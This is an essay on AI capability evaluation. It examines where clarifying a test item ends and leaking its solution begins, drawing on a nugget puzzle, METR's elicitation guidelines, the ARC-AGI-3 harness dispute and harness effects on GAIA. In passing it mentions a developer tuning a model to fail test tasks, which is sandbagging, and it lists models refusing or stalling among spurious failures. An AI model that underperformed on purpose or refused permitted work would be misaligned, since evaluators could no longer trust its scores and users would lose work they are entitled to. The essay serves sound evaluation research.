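# The boundary between clarifying a task and scaffolding its solution in capability tests

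## How the wording of a task enters a capability score

A capability test is a set of problems that an evaluator gives an AI system to find out what the system can do. Developers use these tests to compare models, and governments and outside evaluators use them to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The system receives the problems as text, sometimes with files attached, so it may fail because it lacks the skill or because it misunderstood the text. Evaluators who suspect a misunderstanding rewrite the instructions. If the new wording clarifies the task but also tells the system how to solve it, a higher score no longer means what it would have meant under the original wording. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell where clarification ends and help with the solution begins.

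### The parts of a test

The unit of a test is the *item*, which is one problem together with its wording, its materials and the rule for deciding whether an answer passes or fails. Different groups use different names for it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "task" with nearly the same meaning.

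An item's instructions describe what the system should produce. Its materials are whatever comes with the instructions, such as a table of data or a program that needs repair. A *grader* judges the response. It may compare the answer with a stored one, run the system's program against automatic checks, or pass the response to another language model along with a marking scheme. The *harness* is the software that passes instructions, tools and memory to the model during the test. The harness matters most for agents, which are systems that work through many steps with tools. Anthropic's engineers point out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The *specification* is everything the system learns from any of these sources about what counts as a correct result. An item is *underspecified* if its wording and materials don't settle which results the grader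 should accept.

A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators often let the model attempt each item several times and report the share of attempts that pass. This only involves counting, but concluding that a model "is good at mathematics" because it "passed 70 per cent of these items" is an inference.

The inference is about the *construct*, the skill that evaluators want to measure, as distinct from the score. The term comes from psychology, where it means a quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to language models with a thought experiment. Suppose that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, correlated no better with scores on FrontierMath, a much harder one, than with scores on geography trivia. Even if a model visibly solved mathematical problems, there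 would be no good reason to say that the two tests measure a specifically mathematical skill rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

Psychologists use *construct validity* to mean how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and the classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argued against dividing validity into separate types and for a single concept covering both what a score means and what follows when people act on it. Researchers who build AI benchmarks have adopted the vocabulary more readily than the practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which draws on that review, more than half of them relied on a contested definition of their concept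 or gave none, and slightly less than half were published with no reported validation. A benchmark can measure something well without a written definition, but it is then hard to know how to reword its items, because whether a hint gives away the skill depends on which skill the test is for.

### Two opposite errors

Messick used the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for variation in scores caused by anything other than the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. *The Rasch Model as a Construct Validation Tool*, an article on a statistical model for test results, divides this into construct-irrelevant difficulty and construct-irrelevant easiness. Wording can produce either. A system with the skill may misread the item and solve a different problem, so the grader marks it wrong and its score is too low. This is a *comprehension failure*, meaning that the system failed because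 it attempted something other than the intended task. If the instructions contain part of the solution, a system without the skill can pass, and its score is too high.

More runs don't reduce either error. Repeated attempts reduce the noise from a model's varying output, but every attempt uses the same unclear sentence. The same article notes that irrelevant factors produce reproducible variance, so a score can be very stable and still be inaccurate.

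Anthropic's engineers describe several cases in which scores were too low. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on technical work at the command line, had tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic checks looked for it in one place, so an agent could write a working script and still fail. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, and Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on it. A researcher then found ambiguous specifications, tasks with random elements that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the score was 95 per cent. A score can therefore be far below a system's ability, but wording explains only some unknown part of this increase, since the grader and the harness also changed.

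In the third case, METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found that some of its tasks asked agents to reach a stated threshold while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions therefore scored worse than models that ignored the stated goal. This fault changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, which matters if the test is meant to compare them.

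### One item in four wordings

A small puzzle shows the whole range. A shop sells nuggets only in boxes of 6, 9 and 20. The grader accepts one answer, 43. An evaluator could put the question in any of these ways:

(a) "Which number of nuggets can't you buy?"

(b) "What is the largest whole number of nuggets that no combination of boxes adds up to?"

(c) The question in (b), followed by: "Hint: once you can buy six totals in a row, you can buy every larger total too."

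(d) "List the totals you can buy, in order. Find the first run of six totals in a row. Give the number just before that run."

It's worth working the answer out, because the differences between the wordings lie in the working. Boxes of 6 and 9 alone make only multiples of three, and 43 isn't one. With one box of 20 the customer still needs 23, which isn't a multiple of three either. With two boxes of 20 the customer needs 3, and no box is that small. So 43 is out of reach. The next six totals are all within reach:

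- 44 = 6 + 9 + 9 + 20
- 45 = 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9
- 46 = 6 + 20 + 20
- 47 = 9 + 9 + 9 + 20
- 48 = eight boxes of 6
- 49 = 9 + 20 + 20

Adding a box of 6 to each total from 44 to 49 gives 50 to 55, adding another gives 56 to 61, and so on. Every total above 43 is therefore possible, and 43 is the largest impossible total.

There are 22 whole numbers of nuggets that nobody can buy, beginning with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and any of them answers (a) as written. A system that replies "1" has given a true answer, but the grader marks it wrong. Anthropic's engineers propose that in a good task, two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. Two mathematicians marking "1" as an answer to (a) might well disagree.

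Wording (b) picks out one of the 22 and leaves the entire search to the solver. This is *clarification*, which means adding or changing wording to settle what the item asks. Even (b) conveys a small mathematical fact, that a largest such number exists. An evaluator could avoid this by adding "if there is one".

The hint in (c) is different because it doesn't change which answer is correct. An ideal solver with unlimited computing power would answer 43 with or without it. But the hint helps an ordinary solver a good deal, because the hard part of the puzzle is knowing when to stop, since nobody can check infinitely many totals. Someone who lists the possible totals will meet 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, a run of five, and may conclude that the gaps are over and that the answer is 37. The hint prevents this mistake by giving the length of run that counts, which is six. To find that length unaided,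 the solver must notice that six is the smallest box and see why that matters.

This kind of help, which concerns how to reach the result, is called *scaffolding*. When the wording of a task reveals part of how to solve it, particularly when the writer added that wording for clarity, the fault is called *method leakage*. An evaluator might write the hint in (c) innocently, after seeing systems answer 37 and assuming they had misunderstood the word "largest".

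With (d), the system no longer has to know what the puzzle is about. It can pass by making a list, looking for a run and reading off a number, without ever connecting the last step with the largest impossible total. This is *decomposition*, which means splitting one item into steps that the system would otherwise have had to find. In this example the steps supply the method, including the number six.

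The two errors can even reverse the order of two systems. Take one that can do the mathematics but reads (a) literally, and another that can add and compare numbers but could never have found the stopping rule. The able system fails (a). The other passes (d). (As a test of current models the item would be poor in any wording, since the puzzle has been in print since 1987 and a model may simply remember 43.)

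### Clear wording and generous wording

A clearly worded test can still be hard. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) separates the difficulty of a test from its *task demands*, the other things a system must cope with to show the skill. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers raise the difficulty, while word problems or pictures raise the task demands without making the arithmetic harder. Lowering the demands need not make a test easier, as the nugget item shows. Under (a), a lenient grader would have to accept "1" from a system that did no work, whereas under (b) the system has to solve the whole puzzle.

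Rewriting a prompt tends to both clarify the task and scaffold its solution. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) tested language models on the same programming problems with varying amounts of detail in the prompt. One set of 60 problems, from the ParEval benchmark, required parallel programs, which split their work among several processors. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 66.7% of these at the first attempt with the original prompts and 96.7% with the most detailed ones. On HumanEval, an older and easier set of Python problems, the extra detail made almost no difference.

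The way the prompts were written makes it doubtful that this result shows the model had the skill all along and lacked only a proper description of the task. Zi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the detailed prompts from each benchmark's solutions and told it to describe the solution step by step as a hint for implementing it. They made sure that no prompt contained the complete solution word for word. They then edited or regenerated 25 of the ParEval prompts until the same Qwen model passed at least 80 per cent of the time, so the high final score is partly a result of those revisions.

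Zi and colleagues also found that longer prompts more often specified inputs, outputs and unusual cases, which is clarification, and more often broke the implementation into steps, which is scaffolding. The published example is a function that computes running totals. The original prompt states the goal and shows a sample input with its output. A 25-word version drops the sample and instead describes dividing the input into chunks, summing each chunk and adjusting the partial results. This version is shorter than many clarifications, yet nearly all of it describes the method. How much each kind of detail contributed to the gain is unknown, and Zi and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. The models are also old, and the size of the gain may not carry over to current ones.

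Evaluators still have a reason to keep rewriting prompts. *Elicitation* is the deliberate effort to bring out a model's best performance, and the International Network counts refining instructions to reduce ambiguity as part of it. The Network reasons that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a good one. It also warns that elicitation can overfit to the test, and recommends that evaluators refine their prompts on one group of items and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This split catches a prompt that happens to fit a few particular items, but it wouldn't catch one that gives away a solution method. Suppose the held-out items are all puzzles about boxes of different sizes, and the prompt now mentions that a run as long as the smallest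 box is enough. Scores on the held-out items will rise too, because the hint helps with every one of them.

A harness can also help a model without any change to the task's wording. In a separate post on long-running coding work, Anthropic describes a harness in which an initial agent breaks a product specification into a list of tasks and a coding agent then builds the features one at a time. The instructions are as brief as before, but the harness has divided up the work. Whether that should count against the score depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the model alone or the model together with its harness.

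"Scaffolding" can mean help with the method, but many papers use "scaffold" for the harness. Anthropic's engineers treat "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and the International Network defines scaffolds as the framework that manages an agent's calls, tools and context. An evaluator who reports "a better scaffold" may therefore mean only that the software stopped cutting off long outputs. It's safer to call the software a harness throughout.

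A rewrite of the nugget item can go wrong by leaking the method, as (c) does, or by dividing the problem, as (d) does. It can also change the skill being tested without adding anything that looks like a hint. Suppose an evaluator wants answers in a consistent format and turns (b) into a multiple-choice question: "Which of these totals can't you buy: 41, 42, 43 or 45?" The question is clear and the answer is still 43, but the system now has only four totals to check and never has to work out whether a larger number might also be impossible.

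## Which failures a clearer instruction may excuse

An evaluator who rewords an item after a failure assumes that the system could have done the task but misunderstood the item. Whether that is true depends on what "could have" means. Philosophers have studied this question since the early twentieth century, mostly in relation to people, and some have recently applied their answers to AI systems.

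### The argument from trying

The *conditional analysis* of ability holds that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. A traveller can lift a suitcase, for example, if trying to lift it would get it off the ground. A newer version treats an ability as a disposition, a property that shows only in certain circumstances. *Abilities* (Maier and Kikkert, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from dispositions such as fragility, the tendency to break when struck. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) describes the corresponding view, on which an agent can do something if and only if it has a disposition to do it when trying. A glass that nobody has struck may still be fragile, and hitting the table beside it with a hammer gives no evidence about whether it is.

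*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) proposes that an AI system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks leave open whether a program really tries anything. The framework also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on some occasion).

With these definitions, the case for clarifying has four premises:

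1. A system can do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries to do that task.
2. A system that misread an item was trying to do something else.
3. Failing at something else is no evidence about what would happen if the system tried the intended task.
4. Clearer wording can get the system to try the intended task without raising its chance of success once it tries.

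If all four hold, evaluators may reword and rerun the item, and the new score will better measure the same ability.

The first premise requires reliable success because a program that printed random numbers would eventually print the right one. The "conditions" in the premise are everything around the model that the evaluator could have set differently, including the prompt, the harness and the time allowed. A system that fails under one set of conditions might still succeed under another, just as a person who can read may fail to read in a dark room.

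The second premise requires a judgement about what a program was trying to do. The philosophers who worked out the machine version count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output. They suggest testing this by changing the input. In the nugget puzzle, replacing the box of 20 with a box of 22 changes the correct answer from 43 to 47, so a system that is working on the puzzle should change its answer. Its answer should not change if the nuggets become screws. The philosophers admit that behaviour alone won't always show what a system was aiming at, because different aims can produce the same outputs.

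To illustrate the third and fourth premises, suppose a system gets wording (a), "Which number of nuggets can't you buy?", ten times. In six runs it names some small number, which correctly answers the question as written. In the other four it looks for the largest such number, and in three of those it finds 43. Its score is 30 per cent, which is the share of runs that attempt the intended puzzle (0.4) multiplied by the success rate within those runs (0.75). Clarification should raise only the first figure, whereas scaffolding raises the second. The argument therefore predicts that wording (b), which asks outright for the largest impossible total, will bring the score to about 75 per cent. If it brought the score to 100 per cent over many runs, either the four runs were untypical or the new wording supplied part of the solution.

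The same philosophers divide prompting techniques along this line. They suggest that showing a model a few solved examples is partly a way to get it to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step improves its chances of success once it is attempting that task. That seems right as a first approximation, but a solved example can also show the method, so an evaluator has to check what the examples contain.

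Their rule for discarding runs is stricter than most evaluators would expect. They would decide in advance how to test whether an output is an attempt at the task, apply that test to every output, and discard those that fail, including correct ones. A system told to answer "43" to everything will get the nugget puzzle right without attempting it. An evaluator who reads only the failed runs will excuse misreadings but keep correct answers like this one, so the score can only go up. The philosophers also warn that the verdict weakens as more runs are discarded. If a system attempts the task only on a narrow range of questions, its success on those is little evidence of how it would do on the rest.

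### Two objections and a gap

One objection is that understanding the request may be part of the ability. Suppose a shop manager asks a system for "last month's sales" and it returns a total that includes orders customers later cancelled. The system may be able to compute the total the manager wanted, but a manager choosing an assistant wants one that either works out which total is meant or asks. The run failed to do what the manager wanted, even though it never attempted the intended calculation. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on how the evaluator has described the ability.

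This objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. If the test is meant to measure arithmetic on sales records, the evaluator should say which orders count. If it is meant to measure how well a system handles requests from shop managers, rewriting the request in the style of an exam question removes part of what is being tested. The philosophical account allows for this because it distinguishes a general ability from the ability to do something in the setting where people will use the system. To test the second kind, evaluators should use the kind of wording the system will encounter in that setting.

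A more damaging objection is that the analysis is too generous. The prompt is one of the conditions an evaluator can vary, and some prompts, such as wording (d) of the nugget puzzle, spell out the steps of the algorithm. A system that could never have found those steps will reliably succeed by following them, so by the first premise it can solve the puzzle.

The account guards against rigged conditions by requiring the output to be an attempt at the task. This rules out a prompt that contains the answer, because the system would repeat "43" even after the boxes changed, but it doesn't rule out a prompt that contains the method. If the box of 20 is replaced with one of 22, a system following the steps in (d) will correctly answer 47, and renaming the nuggets won't change its answer. The system therefore counts as attempting the puzzle and succeeding. So the conditional analysis can explain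 why a misreading is no evidence of incapacity, but it doesn't by itself limit how much help an evaluator may put in the prompt.

According to Vetter and Jaster's survey, the dispositional view inherits some of the problems of the older conditional analysis. One well-known problem for the older analysis is that it counts agents as able when they would succeed if they tried, even if they cannot try. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse a request so thoroughly that no wording gets it to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to call it able. One repair is to require that some action open to the agent would lead to success. For evaluators, this means a misunderstanding excuses a failure only if it could realistically be cleared up. If a system still misreads an item after every reasonable rewording, the failure starts to look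 like a limit of the system.

### Advice for every task, hints for one

METR's March 2024 guidelines draw the missing limit in practical terms. They are for evaluators estimating what a model could do with moderate further work on its training, prompts and harness. The evaluators adjust all three on one set of tasks and score the model on another. They classify each failed attempt as spurious, real or a tradeoff.

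A *spurious failure* has little to do with the underlying skill, and one modest fix removes it on almost any kind of task. The harness may have cut off the end of the instructions. The model may have refused on ethical grounds, waited for a confirmation that wasn't coming, or submitted its answer without checking it, with most of its budget unused. METR lets evaluators repair these failures even during final scoring.

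A *real failure* has no obvious fix. METR's examples include faulty reasoning about a technical point, losing sight of the goal and ignorance of the subject. Evaluators may try to fix real failures using the development tasks, but they must not correct any that occur during final scoring. A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for the current task that might do harm on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, and telling it to check less would help there but cause mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators may either patch tradeoffs during scoring or try to fix them in development and count any that remain as real failures.

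METR applies the same test to missing knowledge. A failure is spurious if the model lacked a fact or piece of advice that evaluators could put in the prompt for every task, such as the current date or instructions for the tools. If the missing hint would help only with a particular task, the failure is real. The conditional analysis lacked this distinction. "Check your answer before you submit it" could go in front of any item. But the hint in wording (c), that six totals in a row are enough, is useless outside puzzles of this kind, so a system that answers 37 because it lacks that hint has really failed.

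The rule is harder to apply to moderately general advice. "When a question asks for the largest number, make sure that no larger one qualifies" would help on the nugget puzzle and many other items, and would make no difference on the rest. But it comes close to naming the mistake that produces 37. Under METR's categories, an evaluator could call this a tradeoff and then choose how to treat it. An evaluator who wanted a high score and one who wanted a low score could therefore treat it differently while both following the guidelines.

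METR treats bugs in the task separately and always counts the resulting failures as spurious. These include cases where the instructions are ambiguous and the agent scores badly after reading them reasonably, such as the answer "1" to wording (a). A far-fetched reading doesn't excuse a failure, and not every misunderstanding comes from ambiguity. For example, 43 is the *Frobenius number* of 6, 9 and 20. If an item asked for the Frobenius number and a system didn't know the term, the wording would still be precise, and METR lists lack of domain knowledge among the real failures. Whether an evaluator should then replace the term with its definition depends on whether knowing the term is part of what the test is meant to measure. The guidelines also suggest a way to notice ambiguity before anyone has read the transcripts. If an agent's scores on one task vary widely, say 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8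 out of ten, the task may have several plausible readings.

METR allows one thing that the argument from trying does not. Under the conditional analysis, an evaluator would discard a run in which the system misread the item, or repeat it with better wording. METR allows repair and repetition, but it also allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That assumes the system would have succeeded if nothing had gone wrong, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Counting such runs as successes makes sense only for an evaluator who would rather overestimate a model than underestimate it.

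METR presented the scheme as a set of informed guesses. When it published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with this method, nor had it confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure form natural groups or respond to further work as expected. The guidelines belong to METR's *Resources*, a collection labelled "beta", version 0.1. There METR says that the method may underestimate a model if evaluators misclassify some failures, and overestimate it if they wrongly treat failures as spurious. Nobody has since published a test of the categories that settles this doubt.

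Later work gives some reason to doubt that fixes transfer as well as the scheme requires. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" in its own checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. If fixes often fail to carry over between tasks, evaluators can't tell whether a piece of advice is general just by reading it, and have to try it on other kinds of tasks.

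### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 games

In a dispute over the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, two organisations applied such rules to the same failures. The benchmark consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that built it, explains in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and what counts as winning, and then win. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn, but it doesn't tell the model what counts as winning.

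The first objection to the argument from trying applies fully here. An evaluator who explained the goal of a game would make the task clear, but would also stop testing one of the skills the benchmark measures, which is working out the goal. A model that pursues the wrong goal has therefore failed, even if clearer wording would have prevented the mistake.

A game can still be unclear, so ARC Prize has ten members of the public try each one without instructions. If fewer than two finish it, the game goes back to its developer, who examines where players got stuck, since a level that stops many players often has unclear mechanics. ARC Prize thus uses human results to judge clarity, where METR uses the idea of a reasonable reading.

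ARC Prize also excused some of its human players, as the argument from trying recommends. A few participants hurried through the games with little effort and abandoned the hard ones. ARC Prize concluded that they had probably misunderstood how the payments worked, and it left their sessions out of the analysis.

ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system used, then squaring the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level. One that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent, but the harness stops a system that reaches five times the baseline. A system that keeps having to relearn a game's rules therefore loses far more than it would under a simple pass mark.

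In July 2026 OpenAI objected to how the official ARC-AGI-3 harness handled its models' memory. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, which surprised the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes. *Retained reasoning* keeps the earlier private reasoning available, and *compaction* summarises a long history instead of cutting it. The score on those games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

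OpenAI has a good case under METR's rule. The two settings contain nothing about the games and apply to any long task, and OpenAI says that it trains its models with them and uses them in its own products. A fix that general seems to repair a spurious failure. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI, because ARC Prize measures models against human players, who did not have to forget their own reasoning after every move.

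However, OpenAI reported these numbers for its own model on the public games. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because anyone can study those games in advance. Its paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but its *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder than the semi-private set used for testing commercial models. A threefold gain on one set may therefore not be threefold on another.

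In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defends its Standard harness by saying that it provides all the information required to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write in its visible notes. The foundation believes that a future general intelligence should manage under these conditions. This defence has some merit, because deciding what to remember is plausibly part of learning an unfamiliar game, and a harness that keeps everything takes that decision away from the model.

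METR's lists don't settle the question, because forgetting appears in all three categories. If a bug in the harness garbles the record of past actions, the failure is spurious. If the model can't compress what it has learned into the space available, the failure is real. If the harness summarises or omits part of the history to save space and loses something important, the failure belongs with the tradeoffs. OpenAI's complaint resembles the first case and ARC Prize's defence the second. Which one fits depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to measure note-taking, which isn't among the four skills ARC Prize names in its paper (exploration, modelling, setting goals, and planning and execution).

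### A hand-built harness and two scores for one model

ARC Prize also distrusts harnesses because their builders can put their own intelligence into them. As an extreme example, the foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying recorded human play. Less extreme designs are harder to judge. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, the benchmark doesn't specify how a harness should present a game. A harness can pass on the raw image, or give the model a summary of the objects on the screen or a list of what changed since the last move.

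METR's rule has to mean advice that would suit tasks in general, because a hint that suits every item in one test can still supply part of the ability being tested. A summary of objects, for example, would be useful in every game, but it would partly interpret the screen for the model and be useless on most tasks outside the benchmark. ARC Prize applies much the same standard to what it calls "domain-specific overfitting", which covers harnesses that raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 without improving performance anywhere else.

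The foundation's main evidence is an experiment from before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one built at Duke University. On BP35 it scored 0.0 per cent both ways. ARC Prize's paper concludes that neither seeing the grid nor the format of the exchange causes the models' trouble, since the right handcrafted strategy overcomes it. It also concludes that engineered harnesses are no good for measuring progress, because success on games their builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen games.

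The TR87 result supports the first conclusion, at least for that game. The published pair of scores doesn't support the second as directly as the paper suggests, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the builders worked with. The Duke harness carried over almost perfectly to TR87 and not at all to BP35. It was also fairly general, since it let the model run Python code to search and reorganise the record of its own actions. One explanation is that Opus 4.6 failed TR87 because it lost track of what had happened and failed BP35 for some other reason. ARC Prize reports that results were sharply split across the two sets of games, which may well justify its conclusion, but its published example shows a harness that fixes some failures and not others.

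In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games under both arrangements. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

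| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the developer's memory features, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Under the Standard harness it matters a great deal, but more effort doesn't always raise the score, since Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model that does no private thinking puts more of its working into the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The bottom row also makes it doubtful that retained reasoning explains all of the improvement from the memory features. With the effort set to "none" there should be little private reasoning to retain, yet the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Compaction may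 account for much of that rise, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread, Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, mixed results from two different harnesses. TNW had published that comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement between two models from one company.

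### What the score is for

Astra's two scores are both correct, but they measure different things, as ARC Prize itself says. The Standard harness compares models under one neutral interface, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory its developer built for it. An evaluator deciding whether to reword an item or add advice should likewise start with the purpose of the score.

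When a test is used to estimate risk, a score that is too low is the more serious error. METR gives three reasons for improving a model's performance before judging it. Someone may steal a model, or its developer may release it openly, and then others can train it further. Users may find better prompts than the evaluators did. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to hide if the evaluators try to improve its performance. The guidelines therefore forbid researchers to lower a score by choosing which runs to exclude. AISI also tries to measure the upper limit of what a model can do. Its methods include external tools and prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts. The model must still find those parts itself, whereas wording (d) of the nugget puzzle supplies them.

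An evaluator of risk may even have reason to give a hint that METR's rule excludes. AISI uses elicitation to represent different kinds of malicious users, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Suppose the nugget puzzle stood for a step in some dangerous project. A trained mathematician working with the model could easily supply the hint about six totals in a row, so a test that withholds it will underestimate what the two can do together. If the concern is a novice, the hint is help that the real user would not have. The evaluator should report the score as describing a model working with a particular kind of person. METR's rule is suited to measuring how far the model gets on its own.

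However much help evaluators give, they can't establish the upper limit of a model's ability, because a failure may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt. A success shows that the model can do at least that much. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports that METR's paper on time horizons, which measure how long a task AI systems can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. He adds that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two of the models and less on the others. A judgement about risk therefore needs a margin added to the figures, and a ranking based on them compares models that received different amounts of help.

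Unequal treatment is the serious error when comparing models, and the obvious remedy is to test them all the same way. ARC Prize tries to extend this to humans, giving every test-taker the same procedure so that nobody gains from extra information, context or strategy. The philosophers behind the conditional analysis object that the same prompt or harness may hold one model back more than another, so a fair comparison should find the conditions that suit each model best. On that view, a test that discards private reasoning puts a model at a greater disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning.

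Starace ran five models from three companies on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and tested each model with three harnesses. One was a simple loop of thinking and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a complete plan before it began. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the harness, or by 14 points if runs spoiled by a software defect are counted as wrong answers instead of excluded. On the same questions, the harness with a reviewer beat the simple loop for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's, so whichever harness an evaluator picked would have favoured some models over others. The simple loop also came with a slightly different set of tools, which may explain part of its weakness.

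If each model is tuned separately, its score depends on how much effort went into the tuning. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Ranking models by their best scores would therefore partly rank the teams that had worked on them. A common harness can also favour some models, but everyone can inspect it and complain, as OpenAI did.

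GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3 per cent is a poor estimate of how well it can learn a new game, because changing settings unrelated to games removed part of the shortfall. The score is reasonable for ranking models tested under the same restriction. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels each one. It enables no extra tools by default and says it will declare any it does enable.

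## When two wordings set the same task

After evaluators settle what a score is for, they still have to decide whether a reworded item sets the same task as the original. People usually judge this by eye. The nugget puzzle is a good place to look for a better method because its four wordings differ so much. Wording (a) is a vague question about which number of nuggets a customer can't buy, (b) specifies the largest such number, (c) adds the hint about six totals in a row, and (d) lists the steps.

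### Same answer, same mapping, same skills

The simplest criterion is that two wordings set the same task if they have the same correct answer. Wordings (b), (c) and (d) all have the answer 43, so they count as the same task. By this criterion, an evaluator may add the solution method to any item, or even replace the puzzle with "What is 40 plus 3?"

Some items have many acceptable answers, such as a coding item where any program that passes the checks will do, so a better version compares the full sets of answers that a fair grader would accept. This comparison reveals the fault in (a), whose wording fits 22 totals, while (b) fits only one. But it doesn't distinguish (b) from (c), (d) or "What is 40 plus 3?", because 43 is the only acceptable answer to all four.

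A stricter criterion requires two wordings to have the same answer for every choice of box sizes. "What is 40 plus 3?" fails because its answer is always 43. Wording (d) also fails, though less obviously. Suppose a shop sells only boxes of 8 and 9 nuggets. Five boxes can hold any total from 40 to 45, so a system that follows (d) will find six totals in a row, stop, and answer 39. But the right answer is 55, which nobody can buy because six boxes hold at most 54 nuggets and seven hold at least 56. The steps in (d) are reliable only when the smallest box holds six nuggets or fewer.

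An evaluator can fix (d) by asking for as many consecutive possible totals as there are items in the smallest box. The steps then work for any shop that has a largest impossible total, but they still tell the solver which method to use. A rewrite that changes the mapping from inputs to outputs certainly changes the task, but one that preserves the mapping may still supply most of the solution.

Requiring the same skills is too strict a repair. It rules out both versions of (d), but it also rules out (b) as a rewrite of (a), because (a) takes some skill in guessing what the asker means and (b) doesn't. Every clarification spares the solver some guessing, so no clarification would leave the task unchanged. An evaluator could sensibly reply that only the skills under test count, but there is no single list of skills that the item requires, because different solvers reach the same answer using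 different skills. One system may search through the totals, another may remember the answer, and a third may know a theorem that makes the hint in (c) superfluous.

### A solver that never struggles with the work

A more usable criterion is whether an added sentence would make a difference to an *ideal solver*, which has all the background knowledge the test expects and unlimited computing power. Such a solver can fail only because it doesn't know what the evaluator wants. The sentence is clarification if it changes the ideal solver's answer or makes it surer which answer the grader will accept. Otherwise the sentence only saves work for lesser solvers, and is scaffolding. This criterion is a proposal, and evaluators have no agreed standard to compare it with.

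The difference between wordings (a) and (b) of the nugget puzzle can be measured in bits. A *bit* is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Halving the number of equally likely possibilities removes one bit, so *n* equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty. An ideal solver that reads (a) knows at once which 22 totals are impossible, but not which one the grader has stored. If all 22 are equally likely, its uncertainty is log₂ 22, or about 4.5 bits. Wording (b) leaves only one possible total, so the uncertainty is zero.

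| Wording | Totals that still fit | Ideal solver's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
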